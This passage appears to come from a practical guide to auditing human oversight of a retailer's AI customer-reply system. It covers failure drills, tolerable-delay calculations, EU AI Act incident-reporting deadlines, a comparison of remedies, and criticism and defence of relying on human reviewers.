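The retailer should repeat the drill once it has redirected the alert to the on-call technician's phone, and again after changes to the rota, the software or the people on call. The auditor should vary the fault, because staff who have been through one frozen feed will recognise the next one sooner. If the firm will agree to only one live drill a year, a bank holiday weekend is the best time for it, because a firm that responds quickly then will probably manage on an ordinary working day too. A good result on a working day would be little help in predicting the response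 over a holiday.

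## Rating the findings and choosing what to change

The retailer's auditor has found more problems than the firm can fix at once. To rank them, she needs to know how much harm one wrong output does, how many would go out before somebody stopped them, and how long after release the firm can still undo the effect.

### Calculating the tolerable delay

Call the harm per wrong output *h* and the number of wrong outputs per hour *r*. *T* is the detection latency plus the containment time, and *W* is the time after release in which the firm can still reverse an output. When somebody stops the failure, the firm can undo whatever went out in the last *W* hours, but not the rest:

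lasting harm = *h* × *r* × (*T* − *W*)

If *W* is longer than *T*, there is no lasting harm. If the process owner will accept harm *B* from one failure, the longest tolerable delay is

*T* = *W* + *B* ÷ (*h* × *r*)

and the maximum tolerable detection latency is that figure minus the containment time.

Suppose a wrong delivery date costs the retailer £5 in apologies and extra messages. The process owner's limit of 20 wrong replies from one fault then amounts to £100. She sets *W* to zero because some of the replies concern parcels due the next morning. For the frozen feed, the formula gives 100 ÷ (5 × 6) hours, the same 3 hours 20 minutes as before. But containment at night takes more than 70 minutes, not 40, which leaves less than 2 hours 10 minutes for detection, and detection took 11 hours 5 minutes in the drill.

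In a refund process, by contrast, a fault might pay out five wrong refunds an hour at £60 each, or £300 an hour. If the firm could cancel each payment within two hours of making it, and the owner accepted a loss of £600, the failure could last 2 + 600 ÷ 300 = 4 hours. Each extra hour in which the firm can cancel a payment gives it another hour to notice the fault.

*B*, the limit the owner picks, is the least reliable number here, since an owner who has already seen the drill results may pick a limit that the firm meets. The auditor should get the limit in writing before the owner sees the results. For decisions about people, such as rejected job applications, a limit on the number of people affected makes more sense than a sum of money.

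She then rates each finding:

- **High:** one failure could do more lasting harm than the owner accepts.
- **Medium:** wrong outputs reach customers on ordinary days, but the finding accounts for less than that limit per day.
- **Low:** records are missing, but she knows of no wrong output that resulted.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

For some systems, the law also limits how long a firm may take to report a failure after recognising it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, an article in the Polish legal newspaper Gazeta Prawna, lists four kinds of harm that make an incident serious: death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible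 disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

| Incident | Latest time to report after becoming aware of it |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

Providers must report sooner if they establish sooner that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. They may send an incomplete report and complete it later. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and tell the provider about serious incidents, according to Gazeta Prawna.

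These deadlines run from the day the firm becomes aware of the incident, so they limit how long it can then take to report it, but not detection latency. A provider that took 88 days to notice an incident and reported it a week later would still meet the 15-day deadline. The notice to Services Australia sat unread for 35.5 hours, which would use up most of a two-day deadline if the authorities counted from its arrival.

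Before informing the authorities, the provider also may not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The firm should therefore save the logs, settings and model version before anyone starts repairs.

It is less clear when Article 73 will have a practical effect. The Future of Life Institute gives a start date of 2 August 2026, and the amending law, reproduced in the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not list Article 73 among the provisions it postpones. But the law postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably apply to few systems until those rules start in December 2027 and August 2028. Official guidance on what to report is also unfinished. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation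 in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the amendments.

### The retailer's findings

| Question | Evidence | Rating | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system draft or act? | A test reply went out at 18:06 with no reviewer at work | Medium | Correct the policy and cap automatic replies at 60 an hour |
| Do replies go out unreviewed? | 420 a night have no approval, about 8 of them wrong | Medium | Read 20 of the newest every morning |
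| Do reviewers catch errors? | They caught 28 of 40 seeded errors and miss about 12 real ones a day | Medium | Show the carrier's date beside the draft, and fix common errors at the source |
| How long would a failure go unnoticed? | 11 hours 5 minutes in a weekday drill | High | Send the alert to the on-call phone |
| Can anyone stop the system at night? | The technician could not do so in 70 minutes | High | Give her the permission and a written rule for stopping |
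| Can the firm reconstruct a case? | The model version and the old delivery status were missing | Low | Store both with each reply |

The two high findings come first, partly because they take little work to fix. But the medium ones involve far more wrong replies. Even if each of the four frozen feeds the auditor found in a year had produced 73 wrong replies, the total would be about 290. Ordinary errors, at 20 a day, come to 7,300 a year, and 20 is also the most wrong replies the owner will accept from a single fault.

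### Comparing the remedies

A remedy that works well for one failure can do nothing for another. The table shows what each remedy would do if a feed froze at 22:00, which would otherwise lead to 73 wrong replies.

| Remedy | Effect on the frozen feed | Cost to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate, staffed all night | Reviewers stop most wrong replies | 28 reviewer-hours a night |
| Hold night replies for review in the morning | Nothing goes out overnight, and reviewers stop most wrong replies | 28 reviewer-hours a day, and customers wait up to 14 hours or longer |
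| Send each reply after an hour's delay | No wrong replies if somebody stops the system within the hour, otherwise nearly all of them | Every customer waits an hour |
| Cap of 60 replies an hour | None, because the system sends only 30 | Almost nothing |
| Alert to a technician who can stop the system | About 5 wrong replies | On-call pay and false alarms |
| Spot checks of 10% through the night | About 14 wrong replies before the first catch | 2.8 reviewer-hours a night |
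| Narrower permissions | None | Loss of some useful functions |
| Switch the system off from 18:00 to 08:00 | Nothing goes out overnight, but up to 84 wrong replies go out in the morning | Slower answers |

If the order-status rule is still in place when the system comes back on at 08:00, the system will answer the night's 420 questions at once using the frozen dates, and 20% of the answers will be wrong. These are the 84 in the last row, which are easy to overlook. Switching the system off helps only if somebody checks a few replies before the backlog goes out.

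The delay works well with the alert. If the alert goes off after 30 minutes and the technician needs another 15 to understand it and stop the system, an hour's delay keeps every wrong reply from reaching a customer.

Caps and narrower permissions don't help with the frozen feed, but they limit worse failures. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which governs the data a system may reach, from action control, which governs what it may do at the moment it acts. A refund system needs both a block on payment functions it doesn't use and a check on the amount each time it pays. An approval gate is the safest of these remedies for an irreversible action. It is also practical if such actions are rare, since reviewing 15 large refunds a day at four minutes each would take one hour.

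### Reviewing 420 replies or 42

Reviewing all 420 night replies before they go out, at 4 minutes each, would take 28 reviewer-hours, or two people working the whole 14-hour night. A 10% spot check would cover 42 replies and take 2.8 hours.

On an ordinary night, about 8 of the 420 replies are wrong, and reviewers with a 70% catch rate would stop about 6. At £15 an hour for a reviewer, checking every reply would cost £420 and prevent about £30 of harm. Each review costs £1, and catching one error takes about 71 reviews (1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.70)), so full review pays for itself only if a wrong output does more than about £71 of harm. If refunds had the same error and catch rates, the retailer could require approval for those above roughly £70 and rely on a cap for the rest. Where the law requires a person to be involved in every decision, the firm has to pay for review regardless of this calculation.

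The spot check also costs £71 per error found, and it finds the error only after the customer has the reply, so it's a poor way to correct ordinary errors. Its value is in finding faults that nobody predicted, such as replies that reveal another customer's address. Even then, the 2.8 hours understate the time the firm would pay for, because they are spread out at 12 minutes in every hour and somebody would have to be paid to stay awake for the other 48.

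Reading 20 of the newest replies each morning takes 80 minutes. If a fault has made 20% of them wrong, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or 95%, so an unexpected fault is unlikely to run for days. Whichever option the firm chooses, the checker needs access to the carrier's tracking page, because the order record would show the same frozen date as the reply.

### The case against adding reviewers

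Adding human review, the usual recommendation when outputs go out unchecked, could increase the number of wrong replies that reach the retailer's customers. If the same six reviewers also had to approve the night replies, their average time per reply would fall from 1.8 to 1.5 minutes. They would see all 48 of the day's wrong drafts and would have to catch at least 58% of them to keep the number reaching customers at today's 20. They catch 70% now but might catch a smaller share with less time, and the firm would need a new seeded-error test to find out.

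Ben Green (2021) argues more broadly, in a paper on government algorithms, that people are generally unable to do the oversight that policies ask of them. He says that requiring it anyway makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. He and a co-author give companies the same warning in an article summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021). The University of Michigan's Ford School quotes him in *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) on Google's process for banning Gmail accounts, where the overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

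The EDPS warns against treating human oversight as a "safety net" that justifies using a defective system. Managers who expect reviewers to catch errors have less reason to test or repair the system. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

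The retailer's figures support part of this criticism. Halving the system's error rate would reduce the wrong replies reaching customers from 20 a day to 10. Reviewing every night reply would reduce them only to about 14, even with enough staff to keep the catch rate at 70%. The firm could start by having the system tell customers that it has no current delivery date whenever the carrier's data is old.

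But the same evidence suggests that people can catch AI errors. The retailer's reviewers stop about 28 wrong replies a day. Green himself cites an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's wrong risk scores. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which makes it something to measure in each process. When reviewers have the time, information and authority they need, a firm has good grounds for relying on them to the extent that tests show they catch errors.

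Green's proposal is closer to this reply than his criticism suggests. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show empirical evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval before adopting it. A company could adapt this by asking the process owner for the results of a seeded-error test before launch and having someone outside the process, such as the board, approve the system. His objection still applies strongly to firms that add a reviewer and never measure what she catches.

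### Making review work better

One proposal is for reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer. The EDPS says some radiologists are encouraged to do this and that it can reduce automation bias in work that is not urgent, but it doesn't say by how much. At the retailer, a reviewer could record whether a customer may return an item before the system's draft appears. The firm would lose some of the time the system saves, but would learn how often reviewers disagree with the system and how often they then change their minds. A reviewer who nearly always switches to the system's answer, even when it is wrong, provides little oversight.

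Firms can also ask reviewers to give a reason when they agree with the AI, so that approval isn't the easier choice. Spending ten seconds on a reason for each of the 1,980 replies under review would take 5.5 reviewer-hours a day, so the retailer should ask for reasons only where the stakes are higher, such as when it refuses a return.

A second reviewer can help most if she doesn't know what the first one decided. If each misses 30% of errors independently, both will miss only 9%. The same errors are probably hard for both, though, so the true figure would be higher. Adding the second reviewer also doubles the cost of review.

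Reviewers may also get worse over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people lose the skill to check a task once AI does it for them. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. The article doesn't measure this loss among office staff, so its speed is uncertain. As a precaution, each reviewer could write a few replies from scratch every week, which would take little time. Repeated seeded-error tests would show whether the catch rate was falling.

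### When to repeat the audit

An audit describes the process as it was on the day of the tests. The auditor doesn't have to repeat everything after each change, only the tests whose results the change could affect:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | The error rate and the seeded-error test |
| New permission or tool | The list of release points, and the test of what happens if nobody acts |
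| Higher volume | The capacity calculation and the tolerable delay |
| Fewer staff or a new rota | The working-hours test and the failure drill |

The AI Act has its own trigger, but it is too coarse for this purpose. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, most high-risk systems already in use when the new rules start will be subject to them only after "significant changes in their designs". Adding a sentence to the prompt may not count as a significant change, though it could change how the system answers every question about returns.

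Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. The retailer's vendor updates the model without notice, so the contract should require notice. Until it does, the auditor should recheck a small sample of drafts every month. Volume can also rise gradually. If the system sent 60 automatic replies an hour at night instead of 30, a frozen feed would produce 12 wrong ones an hour and the tolerable delay would fall to 1 hour 40 minutes. If containment still took 70 minutes, that would leave 30 minutes for detection, with no margin because the retailer's alert takes 30 minutes to go off.
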